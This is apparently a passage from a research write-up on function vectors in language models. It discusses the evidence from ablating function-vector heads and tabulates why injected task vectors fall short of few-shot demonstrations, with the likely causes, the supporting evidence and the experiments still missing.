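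Yin and Steinhardt's ablations show that few-shot accuracy depends heavily on function-vector heads, but not that these heads are the only route for task information. Ablating them could cause a large loss even if a second route exists, because that route may depend on them. A partial loss wouldn't prove that a second route exists, since other components may compensate for the ablated heads (self-repair).

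### The likeliest cause of each gap

The evidence for the causes in this table is strongest for long outputs, where changing the token at which researchers extract and inject the vector changes the result. For calibration and many-shot gains, no one seems to have measured the gap itself.

| Gap | Likeliest cause | Main evidence | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format and possible answers | Other heads supply some of this information, and the selection test tends to miss them | Vectors work much better in shuffled-label prompts, which show the format and the answers | Choose heads by their effect on bare queries, then supply the format and the list of answers separately |
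| Classification | The vector promotes the labels too weakly, and averaging removes what distinguishes them | Learned task vectors beat demonstrations on average; promoting both labels is nearly enough on film reviews | Replace the heads' averages with their exact outputs for each query |
| Calibration | Unknown | No direct measurement | Compare expected calibration error with a bare query, a vector and demonstrations |
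| Several steps behind a short answer | Extraction, at least for some tasks | In GPT-J, a composed vector from the same ten heads scores 60% on capital cities, against 15% for the extracted vector | Train a vector for each composite task and compare all vectors at their best strength |
| Long outputs that mix different steps | The information becomes usable only at later tokens | In Gemma 3, vectors from the commas trigger the next step far more often than vectors from the colon | Extract function vectors from the same heads at every comma |
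| Mappings that depend on the query | A blend of examples loses the direction of the mapping | Llama-7B capitalises or lower-cases letters with a vector, but often uses the wrong case when the task mixes both | Train one vector on the mixed task to see whether any fixed vector works |
| Many-shot gains | Unknown, though redundancy between examples may limit the gain | In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a weighted sum of single-example vectors closely matches the full vector, but the main tests stop at ten examples | Extract vectors from prompts of up to several hundred examples, with the number of prompts fixed |
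| Copying from the demonstrations | Averaging removes the pairs, and other heads probably look them up | Disabling induction heads greatly reduces accuracy on arbitrary labels, but some may also be function-vector heads | Repeat the arbitrary-label test while sparing the function-vector heads, and inject single-prompt vectors for invented pairs |
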